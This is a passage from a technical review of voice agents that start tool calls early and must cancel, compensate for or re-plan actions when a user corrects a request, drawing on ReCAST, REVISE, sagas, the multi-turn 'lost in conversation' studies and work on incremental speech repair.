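The test set, ReCAST, consists of synthetic requests involving times, amounts, places and contacts. Each request that contains a correction has a counterpart without one. The two have identical audio until they diverge, so the earlier audio contains no clue that a correction is coming. The main test uses 1,200 recordings with corrections, in two voices that were not in the training data.

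| Policy | Launches on | Stale executions | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | the final transcript | 0.58% | 8.68 s |
| LocalAgreement-2 | two matching readings | 50.00% | 3.95 s |
| Confidence threshold | a confidence of 0.95 | 21.08% | 5.63 s |
| Stream RAG, adapted | every new reading, in parallel | 50.00% | 5.31 s |
| Berkeley design, adapted | the first reading | 50.00% | 3.48 s |
| RASSG | three matching readings, then may cancel | 3.15% | 3.68 s |

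The delay is measured from the moment the user has spoken the final value, and the average covers only successful runs. The adapted Berkeley design launches everything immediately. If it applied the Berkeley rule for holding sensitive tools, it would behave like the waiting policy.

Three quite different policies had a stale rate of exactly 50%. That suggests the figure comes mainly from how the test sets its deadlines and corrections, so it is a poor guide to how often such policies would fail in practice.

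Compared with waiting, RASSG saved five seconds per request but caused 2.57 more stale executions per hundred requests. Starting early was therefore worthwhile on these requests only if a stale execution is less bad than about three minutes of waiting (5 / 0.0257 ≈ 195 seconds). Every request in this test contained a correction, so the added risk would be smaller in a normal mix of requests.

### Which parts of the method matter

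Changing one part of RASSG at a time gave these results on the same recordings:

| Version | Stale executions | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, three readings | 3.15% | 3.68 s |
| Without cancellation | 49.92% | 4.43 s |
| Without reuse of progress | 3.06% | 4.51 s |
| One reading | 28.78% | 3.04 s |
| Two readings | 16.86% | 3.27 s |
| Four readings | 0.88% | 4.45 s |

Almost all the protection comes from cancellation. The version without cancellation launched the same calls at the same times and still updated them when new arguments arrived, but about half the updates came after the deadline. Cancellation also shortened the delay, because a late replacement has to start from the beginning.

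Part of this gain comes from cancelling and relaunching. After a cancellation, the agent can launch the tool again as soon as the launch condition holds, and the new call gets a full cancellation window. For example, an agent could cancel a booking for Rome, book Rome again, and still have time to hear "Milan". A real booking service might charge for repeated bookings or block them.

Reusing progress saved 0.83 seconds and made almost no difference to safety. The slightly lower stale rate without it comes from a single recording.

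Taking more readings makes the agent slower but prevents more stale executions. Going from two readings to three added 0.40 seconds and prevented 13.7 stale executions per hundred requests, which is worthwhile if a stale execution is worse than about 3 seconds of waiting. Going from three to four added 0.77 seconds and prevented another 2.3, which is worthwhile only if a stale execution is worse than about 34 seconds of waiting. *RASSG* uses three, but a developer whose tools send messages or spend money should probably use four.

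### Results on public speech sets

The results were much worse on two public datasets, the 100 recordings of Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 and 2,145 requests with corrections from Audio2Tool. Delay on these sets is measured from the end of the recording.

| Policy | Full-Duplex-Bench-v3: stale | Delay | Audio2Tool: stale | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 40.00% | 23.9 s | 52.73% | 9.2 s |
| LocalAgreement-2 | 65.00% | 9.2 s | 62.91% | 8.1 s |
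| RASSG | 57.00% | 11.1 s | 54.65% | 8.8 s |

RASSG had fewer stale executions than any other early policy on both sets, but its stale-execution rate was still above 50%. Most of these errors came from the parser, a compressed language model with 3 billion parameters that had to turn each transcript into a complete plan. Waiting for the user to finish doesn't prevent an error if the parser still gets the plan wrong from the full transcript.

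According to the published percentages, all 40 Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 recordings that failed with waiting also failed with RASSG's early start, and another 17 failed only with RASSG. On Audio2Tool, RASSG added about 41 failures to the 1,131 that occurred with waiting, and it saved only 0.4 seconds. Starting early would be worthwhile there only if a stale execution is less bad than making the user wait about 21 seconds.

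Even when the parser's final plan was right, RASSG did worse on Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 than on the synthetic requests. Judging by the rates, the final plan was right in 28 Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 recordings, and RASSG acted on an outdated plan in 9 of them and LocalAgreement-2 in 14. On Audio2Tool, the corresponding rates were 3.3% for RASSG and 20.1% for LocalAgreement-2. Many requests in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 need several tool calls, so more values can change after the launch.

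All three tests simulated the tools and treated their running times, cancellation windows and costs as fixed and known. Real services vary, and the last-moment rule leaves little room for error. If the deadline comes half a second earlier than expected, a cancellation planned for the last 0.34 seconds will arrive too late. Cancelling earlier would leave a safety margin but would also discard progress more often.

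### Keeping work that is still valid

RASSG's time savings also depend on tools that can keep their progress when an argument changes. If the destination changes from Rome to Milan, a booking tool that has logged in and loaded the passenger's details can carry on, but one that has been comparing fares to Rome has to start again.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REVISE*, worked out which parts of a larger task can survive a correction. Like the incremental unit model, their system records what each step depended on. When the user changes something, it assigns one of five actions to each step. For an agent planning a trip to Rome, a change to Milan might have these effects:

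- Cancel: stop the flight search for Rome that is now running.
- Avoid: don't start the planned hotel search in Rome.
- Recompute: repeat the finished weather lookup, this time for Milan.
- Continue: let a calendar check for June 1 finish.
- Reuse: keep the passenger details already loaded.

The system reuses a result only if the data behind it, the decision that led to it, and the earlier results it relied on are all still valid. Any effect on the outside world must also still be authorised. The system checks these conditions again just before making a result final, in case the user has made another correction. If its records are incomplete, it repeats more of the work, or all of it if necessary.

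Qi and colleagues found no stale outputs or effects in 15,939 test runs. The tests held back every tool effect until the final check, so they didn't cover actions with their own cancellation deadlines.

The system avoided a lot of repeated work, but users would hardly notice the difference in speed. In one application, it made 56% fewer calls to the language model than a full restart, and 44% fewer than restarting from the first affected step. The median time to complete a request was only 6% lower than when restarting from that step, and in replays of code reviews the median didn't measurably change. Cutting work doesn't speed up a request if the slowest chain of steps still has to run again.

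Typed sessions with coding agents give some evidence of how often such cases arise. In 118 of 5,825 sessions, a later message from the user was waiting for delivery while the agent was still working. Qi and colleagues checked 30 of these messages by hand and found that 20 revised the request. In 6 of the 20, part of the work seemed independent of the change. Spoken self-corrections come much sooner after the original words, so a voice agent will usually have less work to save.

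### When nobody confirms the cancellation

RASSG treats a cancellation as successful only once the tool has acknowledged it. Many tools offer no such acknowledgement. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets an agent send a notice to cancel a request. The server should stop and send no response, but it may ignore the notice if the work is finished or if it can't cancel the request. The notice may also arrive too late. The lack of a response therefore doesn't show whether the agent has prevented the booking.

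Under the protocol, the agent should also ignore any response that arrives after a cancellation. This is sensible for a search, but a late response to a booking may contain the confirmation number the agent needs to cancel the ticket. The program around the model should keep such responses, even if it hides them from the model.

Google's interface for live voice agents leaves it to the developer to undo cancelled actions. When a user interrupts the agent, the interface can send the developer's program a list of tool calls that should not have run. If those calls had side effects, the program "may attempt to undo the tool calls", according to pub.dev's *BidiGenerateContentToolCallCancellation class*. The interface sends this list only when the user interrupts the agent's turn, so it doesn't cover a user who corrects a city while the agent is still silent.

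An agent that doesn't know whether an action went through may also repeat it. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UndoBench* by letting an operation succeed and then dropping the confirmation. They ran two small Llama models on 12 business tasks, such as a wire transfer, and paired each faulty run with a normal one. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Where they did, they completed the paired faulty run only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53.3% of runs. Commercial models showed a similar gap.

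A common safeguard is an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The keys eliminated duplicates on the three operations whose servers supported them, raising success from 40% to 100% on subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% on wire transfers. They had no effect on the other operations, so 45.4% of all runs with keys still produced a duplicate.

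Keys don't protect against a self-correction either. In this test the key depended on the arguments, so a booking for Milan would have a different key from one for Rome, and the server would accept both. After an uncertain cancellation, the agent needs to look up whether the Rome booking exists before it does anything else.

### Compensating for a completed action

Once the deadline has passed, the agent can only take another action to make up for the first. Database researchers call this compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed it for tasks that take too long to lock the database until they finish. A "saga" is a series of smaller transactions T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which takes effect immediately. Every transaction that the system might have to undo has a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. The system guarantees that it either completes the whole series or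 runs

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

It undoes the latest step first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Compensation reverses a transaction's own effect without restoring the earlier state. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations, the agent adds one for its user, and another customer then adds one, making 102. To cancel its user's reservation, the agent has to subtract one, leaving 101. Restoring the old total of 100 would also erase the other customer's reservation from the count.

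Other people may also have acted on the temporary state. While the agent held the last seat to Rome, another traveller may have seen a full flight and booked elsewhere, and cancelling the seat doesn't undo that booking. The user may lose a fee, and the fare may have risen by the time they want the seat again.

Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest compensating for a mistaken letter by sending a second one that explains the mistake, and for a cheque by stopping payment. A transaction that fires a missile may have no compensation. A compensation can also fail, and running it again may produce the same error. For that case, they suggest having alternative code ready or asking a programmer to step in. A voice agent might similarly hand the booking to a member of staff.

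The agent needs to prepare to undo an action before taking it, because the action can destroy the information needed to undo it. *CoAgent* (2026) gives every tool that changes something three parts. "Prepare" saves what the undo will need, such as a copy of a database about to be deleted, "exec" performs the action, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. The design marks tools that send external mail or make payments as unrecoverable, and delays calls to them until no earlier agent's work can still conflict with those calls.

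### Tests of undo in language agents

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes according to what a later correction would require:

| Class | Example | After a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | reading a file | nothing to undo |
| Reversible | creating a file | delete it |
| Compensable | booking a ticket | cancel it and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | a settled payment | no adequate remedy |

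They use "idempotent" to mean read-only. The word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent in that sense, but it isn't read-only, because it can change the setting.

Their system finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the correction, goes back to just before it, and makes a new plan from there. Zhai and colleagues tested it on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as arranging travel. In each run, the user's change contradicted an action the agent had already carried out. A language model then scored the final result from 1 to 5:

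| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Carry on with the new instruction, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as restarting and kept far more of the work. But both gave worse results than knowing about the change from the start. The gap was largest when the user withdrew part of the request. On these tasks, an agent that knew in advance scored 4.94, and one that had to go back scored 2.94.

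The benefit of undoing over carrying on also depended on the model. It was 0.33 points for the combined runs with DeepSeek-V3, 0.18 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.03 with GPT-4o-mini. The agent always received the change as a clear written message, so these tests did not measure whether it would have noticed a spoken correction.

Other systems try to undo actions without relying on the language model. *SagaLLM* (2025) adapted sagas to plans written by language models, saving each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning so that it can reverse the step later. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program logs every call and stores which tool undoes which, for example that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight" and needs the booking's confirmation number. If a call fails permanently, the program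 looks for an alternative, and if there is none, it runs the undo tools in reverse order.

Their hardest test, the "Grand Rollback", asks for flights for three people and makes the third booking fail. The agent then has to cancel the first two. Each system tried the task three times with each of two models:

| System | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with instructions to recover | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
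| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but none of the 12 attempts with the stronger model succeeded. Perera and colleagues attribute its weaker results to hallucinations. In most of their tests, RAC relied on a language model to work out which tool undoes which, so the model's mistakes could also affect the undo step. A developer can avoid this by listing the pairs in advance.

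The test also covers failed bookings but not successful ones that the user no longer wants. If a user changes Rome to Milan after the Rome booking succeeds, no tool reports an error. An agent that starts compensation only after an error would keep the Rome ticket. The agent has to start compensation when the user makes the correction, using its record of which bookings relied on "Rome" to find what to cancel.

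A more serious weakness is that RAC assumes an action has no side effects when it finds no undo tool for it. This is risky for an agent that acts early, because RAC would treat a payment with no refund tool as if it were as harmless as a search. *CoAgent*'s opposite approach is safer.

Support for undo is still rare. Only 27 of the 435 works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describe any rollback mechanism. *Task-State Governance* (2026) presents one of the more careful designs, for agents that operate ordinary applications through their screens. Before rolling anything back, the system shows the user which steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't automatically compensate for. The user can then see, for example, that cancelling a trip will leave a message in someone's inbox.

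## When the model keeps to its first reading of a request

When a user changes Rome to Milan, the program around the language model can cancel the booking and mark every result about Rome as out of date. The model may still plan for Rome, because it reads its own earlier text about Rome before writing the next step. Some agents in *EchoChain* made this kind of mistake with the caffeine-free drink.

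Most research on this problem uses typed conversations, in which the user gives a request in pieces and the model replies after each one. A voice agent that acts early may not have said anything aloud yet, but it has often written notes or tool calls based on an incomplete request. The typed tests are also easier in that later pieces mostly add details, whereas a correction such as "sorry, Milan" contradicts an earlier detail.

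### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into single pieces of information. One of the instructions is a maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the numbers one at a time in later turns.

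A language model proposed the splits. To check that no information was lost, the researchers put all the pieces of each instruction into one message, both in the original order and shuffled. They dropped any instruction whose score fell below 80% of the original score. Two of them then reviewed every remaining instruction.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the request per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. For example, if the model asked how fast Jay works, the simulated user could reveal the piece that gave his speed. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Only the model's best attempt counted, which gave it an advantage over a model that received the whole request and had one try.

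The experiment covered 15 models, with ten runs of each request. These are the average scores out of 100, calculated from the published results for each model:

| Task | Complete request | Request in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 72 | 51 |
| Writing a database query | 88 | 36 |
| Making tool calls | 90 | 51 |
| Solving a maths problem | 87 | 60 |
| Describing a table | 36 | 24 |
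| Summarising documents | 22 | 14 |

On average, models lost 39% of the score they got on complete requests. When all the pieces came in one message, they kept 95% of that score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones. On tool calls, the task closest to a voice agent's work, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 98 to 36.

Laban and colleagues then asked whether the models had become less able or less reliable. They defined a model's aptitude on a request as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still solve most requests in their best runs, but they failed the same requests in other runs.

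These measures exaggerate the contrast between aptitude and unreliability on pass/fail tasks. A model that passes six runs out of ten scores 100 on both, so a large fall in its success rate can leave its aptitude unchanged. The safer conclusion is that the failures are spread over many requests, not concentrated in a few impossible ones.

In a smaller test on 31 fairly complex requests, splitting each request into just two pieces raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49 points.

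Models scored lower when they answered early in a conversation. The average score was 31 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it came in the last fifth. This comparison covers only maths and Python, because in the other four tasks, including tool calls, models usually tried to answer in the first turn. Laban and colleagues didn't control when a model answered, so part of the difference may come from the requests themselves.

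### Restating the request

They also tested whether repeating the user's information would help. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

| What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

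Restating everything at the end recovered 44% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 52% of GPT-4o's. Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. The final restatement also told the model that its previous answers were wrong, which is help a real agent wouldn't have.

Other remedies did little for requests that arrived in pieces. Laban and colleagues report, in the version of their paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, that warning the model in its instructions that requests might arrive this way raised scores by only 1%. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of words, cut its unreliability on complete requests from 18 points to 3 but left it at about 30 on requests in pieces.

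Giving all the pieces to a model that hadn't seen the earlier conversation worked best by far, recovering about 93% of the loss. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to have the model consolidate what they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. A voice agent could do the same without involving the user. At the endpoint, the program would pass the final transcript to a fresh model call, along with results from any searches whose arguments are still current. It would leave out the notes written during the turn, which the Responder in *Heartbeat Thinking* does read.

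### Newer models

The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR. The award committee discussed concerns about the paper's dated models but considered the conclusions still relevant (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

Tests on newer models mostly support the committee. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new figure as a comparison with all the pieces in one message, and the original loss on that basis was about 36%.

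Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested old and new models on the same requests in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. When the request came in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16, GPT-4o 19, DeepSeek V3.2 21 and Qwen3-14B 22. Li and colleagues rescaled the scores, so these figures aren't comparable with the 39%, but within their test Luna's loss was 29% smaller than GPT-4o's. The effect has shrunk, but it was still large in models tested in September 2026.

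Real conversations show a similar pattern, although the evidence is weaker. On patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58 to 50. The scores may have dropped simply because follow-up questions are harder to answer.

### New information during reasoning

A correction can also arrive while the model is still working. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers changed a number or condition in a maths problem, let the model start on it, and then inserted an update that restored the original, much like a user saying "to Rome, sorry, Milan". For programming tasks, the updates changed the starter code or the range of a variable, or added constraints and test cases.

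For each problem, they recorded the model's full reasoning, then cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted the update and let the model continue. The main results cover three models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

Accuracy dropped by up to 60% when the update came late, even though the instructions had warned that updates might arrive. When the update came at the 30% point, roughly 80% of the errors involved what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model mentioned the update in its reasoning, expressed doubt that it was correct, and continued with the old version. GPT-OSS rarely did this, so interrupting a model doesn't inevitably cause it.

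Adding a short note after the update removed the drop on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on competition maths and programming. The note was a statement in the model's own voice that it had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. Continuing from the interruption also usually took less total reasoning than starting again.

A voice agent could use the same addition when it receives a spoken correction, but only if the program can determine that the user made the correction, not someone else in the room.

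Telling a model to answer faster can also make it less accurate. On hard problems, such a request lowered accuracy by up to 30%, largely because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately. A developer may want to send one when the user stops talking, especially if the model has just received a correction.

Wu and colleagues tested one clear, written update at a time, on tasks that didn't involve tools. They couldn't properly test commercial models, whose interfaces don't allow inserting text into unfinished reasoning. The closest evidence on agents partway through a task comes from Zhai and colleagues' simulations of changed requests.

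### Why the first reading persists

One explanation is that the old answer stays in the text the model reads and influences what it writes next. Laban and colleagues' restatement test supports this. Given the same list of requirements, the model scored 14 to 18 points lower at the end of an old conversation than in a new one. Its answers also got longer with each attempt, as if it were adding to the previous answer instead of replacing it. Correct Python programs were 27% longer when the request had come in pieces.

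Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested the explanation more directly. Three models solved 48 of the split maths problems twice, once with their own earlier replies in view and once with only the user's messages:

| Model | Solved with its own replies | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 |
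| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be chance. Mistral-7B failed in an unusual way, tending to keep asking for more information after the user had already given all of it. A model's earlier replies can therefore make it persist in asking questions as well as in a wrong answer.

Şenol also ran 100-turn conversations in which the model had to keep track of, for example, a budget or warehouse stock. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When a program replaced the history with a summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher. The summary was always correct, which a real agent can't guarantee, but the result still supports having the program store the current city and date.

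Removing old replies doesn't always help, though. Li and colleagues took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the request. Scores rose by 22 points on tool calls but fell by 13 on Python tasks, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful code. On the pass/fail tasks, 51% of the failures became passes and 15% of the passes became failures.

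They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. This helped at 32% of the positions, hurt at 11% and changed nothing at the rest. How recent a reply was barely predicted whether removing it would help, so a rule such as "delete the last answer" wouldn't work. For an agent that calls tools, hiding all the old replies looks like the better default, since it improved tool calls for all five models.

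*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that, in real chat conversations, replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries mostly preserved the quality of its answers while using about an eighth of the text.

Another explanation is that training rewards models for answering at once. In guidelines that *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI tells the assistant that it "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the request is too unclear. Trying at once is reasonable for a draft email, which the user can correct, but risky for a booking.

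Training can change the behaviour. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method by which models teach themselves to handle requests that arrive in pieces. It recovered 75 to 100% of the loss, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of task with little extra training, though the smallest model then scored lower on complete requests. Even if training can fix the problem, something else may have caused it. Models also don't always rush to answer. When *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gave models split questions and a document search, they attempted an answer in 44% of their turns and asked for clarification in 41%.

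A model might also fail to notice that anything is missing, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could label a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but when asked to answer it, they typically answered over 95% of the time and rarely asked what the user meant.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. It adds a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, which considerably reduced the drop in performance. But a rewritten request is also more complete, so the improvement is consistent with the other explanations too.

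The explanations are compatible, and the first has the best evidence. It is also the easiest for a developer to act on, because the program controls what the model reads.

### Asking instead of assuming

If a detail is missing, the agent can ask for it, but current models seem to be poor at judging when a question is worth the user's time.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gave six models a choice between acting on their own and asking a person, and told them the penalty for asking. For the two models examined most closely, asking was the better choice up to a penalty of about 5.3, and acting was better above it. None of the six adjusted how often it asked as the penalty rose from 1 to 10. One, a Qwen model, always asked. Another asked in 11% to 89% of cases, depending on the wording of its instructions but not on the penalty. It is therefore safer to let the program decide when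 to ask, since it can apply a rule like the one for confirming an action before it takes effect.

Asking more often doesn't guarantee better results either. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 sessions of simulated office work and completed 3% of the sessions. Claude never asked more than once per session and completed 11%. The models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that the extra questions did harm.

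If a voice agent's question and the user's answer take four seconds, as assumed earlier for confirmations, one unnecessary question wastes about twice the time that a correct early call saved in Peng and colleagues' tests. Asking in the middle of a turn is worse, because it interrupts the user, who may be about to give the missing detail. The agent should leave the detail blank while the user is talking. After the endpoint, if the detail is still missing and a wrong guess would matter, the agent can ask.

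*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked for clarification when an instruction was ambiguous. When they did ask a question, they were usually checking something they had already done. A voice agent can do the same where a mistake would do little harm, for example by turning the heating up two degrees and asking whether that's enough.

Developers also need a way to notice when an agent asks too much. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with missing information, flags three signs of this:

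- The agent repeats a question or asks several very similar ones.
- It asks for something the user has already stated.
- It asks three or more questions and its results hardly improve.

A voice agent's log can record the first two for every call. The third needs a comparison with runs in which the agent couldn't ask.

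## Correcting what the user has already seen or heard

If an agent has silently searched for flights to Rome and the user then says "sorry, Milan", the agent can drop the results without mentioning them. A silent correction is no longer enough once the agent has done something the user can perceive, such as saying "Rome" aloud, highlighting it on a screen or moving a robot arm. The user may already be reacting to what the agent did, so the agent has to correct the user's impression as well as its own records.

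### How a system corrects its own speech

People correct their speech in two ways. In a covert repair, the speaker changes words they have planned but not yet said, and the listener notices nothing. In an overt repair, the speaker has already said the wrong words and has to take them back, often with an editing phrase such as "sorry".

*Towards Incremental Speech Generation in Dialogue Systems* (Skantze and Hjalmarsson, 2010) describes a speech generator that plans a reply as a series of segments and can start speaking before the plan is complete. Each segment consists of smaller units, so the system can also stop partway through one. If the plan changes, the system compares what it has already said with the new plan and looks for a way to continue without an overt repair. Skantze and Hjalmarsson returned to the subject in a 2013 journal article, *Towards incremental speech generation in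 conversational systems*.

Suppose the user pauses after "Find a flight to Rome on June 1". The agent takes the pause for the end of the turn and starts to say, "One moment. I'm checking flights to Rome on June 1." What the user hears next depends on when the correction to Milan arrives:

| Correction arrives after | Repair | The agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| "One moment." | covert, between segments | "I'm checking flights to Milan on June 1." |
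| "I'm checking flights to" | covert, within a segment | "Milan on June 1." |
| "I'm checking flights to Rome" | overt, within a segment | "sorry, to Milan on June 1." |
| "I'm checking flights to Rome on June 1." | overt, between segments | "Sorry, I'm checking flights to Milan." |

An agent can avoid many overt repairs by saying uncertain details last or leaving them out. "I'm checking flights" is true whichever city the user means. In Skantze and Hjalmarsson's example, a customer asks for the price of a doll, and the system can say "it costs" before it knows which object the customer means.

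The developer also marks each segment as committing or not. A request or a statement of fact usually commits the system, while a filler such as "eh" does not and so never needs an apology. In one dialogue, a customer offers 10 crowns for an item. The system starts a counter-offer with "let's say", then changes its plan because the bid is far too low and continues, "or, I mean, that is way too little".

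If the user starts talking while the system is speaking, the system pauses at the next unit boundary and waits for a new plan. If the sound was only a cough or an "mm-hmm", the system resumes where it stopped.

### A test at a flea market

Skantze and Hjalmarsson tested the generator in DEAL, a game in which learners of Swedish haggle with a talking shopkeeper. Instead of a speech recogniser, a hidden typist entered what the player said and could change the text until pressing return. The incremental version received the text as the typist entered it and could start talking as soon as the player stopped. The other version received the text only after the typist had finished. Ten people played each version twice.

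| | Incremental | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts, after the player stops | 0.58 s | 2.84 s |
| Reply ends, after the player stops | 5.02 s | 5.66 s |
| Length of the reply | 4.44 s | 2.82 s |

Players heard the reply start 2.3 seconds sooner but finish only 0.6 seconds sooner. The incremental replies were longer, partly because they often opened with a filler. In recordings of human pairs playing the same game, about 40% of turns also began with a filled pause or a stock phrase.

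Players compared the versions on eight questions. They rated the incremental version significantly higher on politeness, efficiency and how easy it was to know when to speak, but none of these results would stay significant after the usual correction for testing eight questions. The overall preference for the incremental version wasn't significant even without that correction.

Skantze and Hjalmarsson don't report how often the system corrected itself or how players reacted when it did, so their experiment is better evidence for starting with a filler than for spoken self-correction. The system also waited for the player to stop talking, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent speaks during the user's turn.

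### Keeping track of what the user heard

To choose the right repair, an agent has to know which words the user's device has played. This is hard because current speech models produce audio faster than the device plays it. A ten-second reply might reach the device within two seconds. If the user interrupts after three seconds, the model has a record of the whole reply, but the user has heard less than a third of it.

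After an interruption, a developer's program can use a command in OpenAI's interface for voice agents to cut off the audio that the device hasn't played. The server also deletes its text transcript of the reply, so that words the user never heard don't stay in the model's context. If the developer needs to check whether the user heard a particular word, such as "Rome", the program should therefore keep its own record of the words and when each one played.

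The command may not always work as intended. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a developer describes asking for a long answer and interrupting it almost immediately. The model then acted as if the user had heard more than the device had played, and its next remark could seem disjointed. Moving the cut-off point earlier had little effect. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but a developer can easily check by interrupting an agent and asking what it last said.

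The record also affects how an agent should interpret a reply. *SpokenUS* (2026), which describes a simulated user for testing dialogue systems, includes an example in which an assistant is about to book a flight. It has given the time and date and is about to name the destination when the user says "Uh-huh". The assistant treats this as approval and proceeds with the booking. The user never heard the destination, and a record of the played words would show that the assistant still had to confirm the city.

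*IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, pairs each simulated user's interruption with the agent's sentence, cut off where the user interrupted. The user may refer only to details in that shortened sentence or earlier in the conversation. *DuplexLedger* (2026) tests how agents handle two kinds of user speech during a reply. After a correction, the agent should stop the reply and replace the old values. If the user says "yes" or "okay" only to show they are listening, the agent should keep talking, leave the values unchanged, and store no new fact. An agent that confuses the two could record agreements nobody made, as happened in the freight experiment.

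### Taking back something visible

DIUM, a dialogue manager that can undo its own output, apologises after removing a wrong highlight. Buß and Schlangen didn't study whether users want an apology for a highlight that lasted half a second, but they suggest drawing better strategies from human conversation. People tend to repair their own mistakes as soon as they can, and the effort a repair takes depends on the medium and on who starts it.

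A robot may have to correct its speech and its movement together. Kennington and colleagues give the example of a user who says "move the green box to the left" to a robot that hears "grey". The robot sets off towards a grey box and starts to say that it is going to move it. If the recogniser corrects the word before the robot has said "grey", the robot can say "green" instead, but it may already have moved visibly in the wrong direction. A user who sees it turn around while it says only "the green box" may wonder which box it was going for, so the robot may need an overt repair even though its speech contained no mistake.

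### Showing a guess while the user is speaking

Visible actions are harder to take back, so an agent could show nothing until the end of the turn. But if it shows a guess early, the user can correct it sooner.

*Incremental Dialogue System Faster than and Preferred to its Nonincremental Counterpart* (Aist, Allen and colleagues, 2007) compares two versions of a system in a game where a person tells a computer how to arrange shapes and fruit on a map. The incremental version highlights a large triangle halfway through a sentence about it, and can start moving objects while the person is still talking. The nonincremental version acts only after each utterance.

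Each version processed the same recorded utterances, in 11 dialogues of two utterances each. The incremental version averaged 44 seconds per dialogue and the other 53, a saving of 17%. Objects in this game take time to move across the screen, and the incremental version did some of the moving during the speech. An agent whose actions finish instantly would save less.

Eighteen people then watched videos of the dialogues and rated each for speed, accuracy, how well the actions matched the request, and how satisfied they would have been as the speaker. Their satisfaction ratings were higher for the incremental version, even after a statistical adjustment for the other three ratings. Aist and colleagues think this is because the incremental version seemed more natural.

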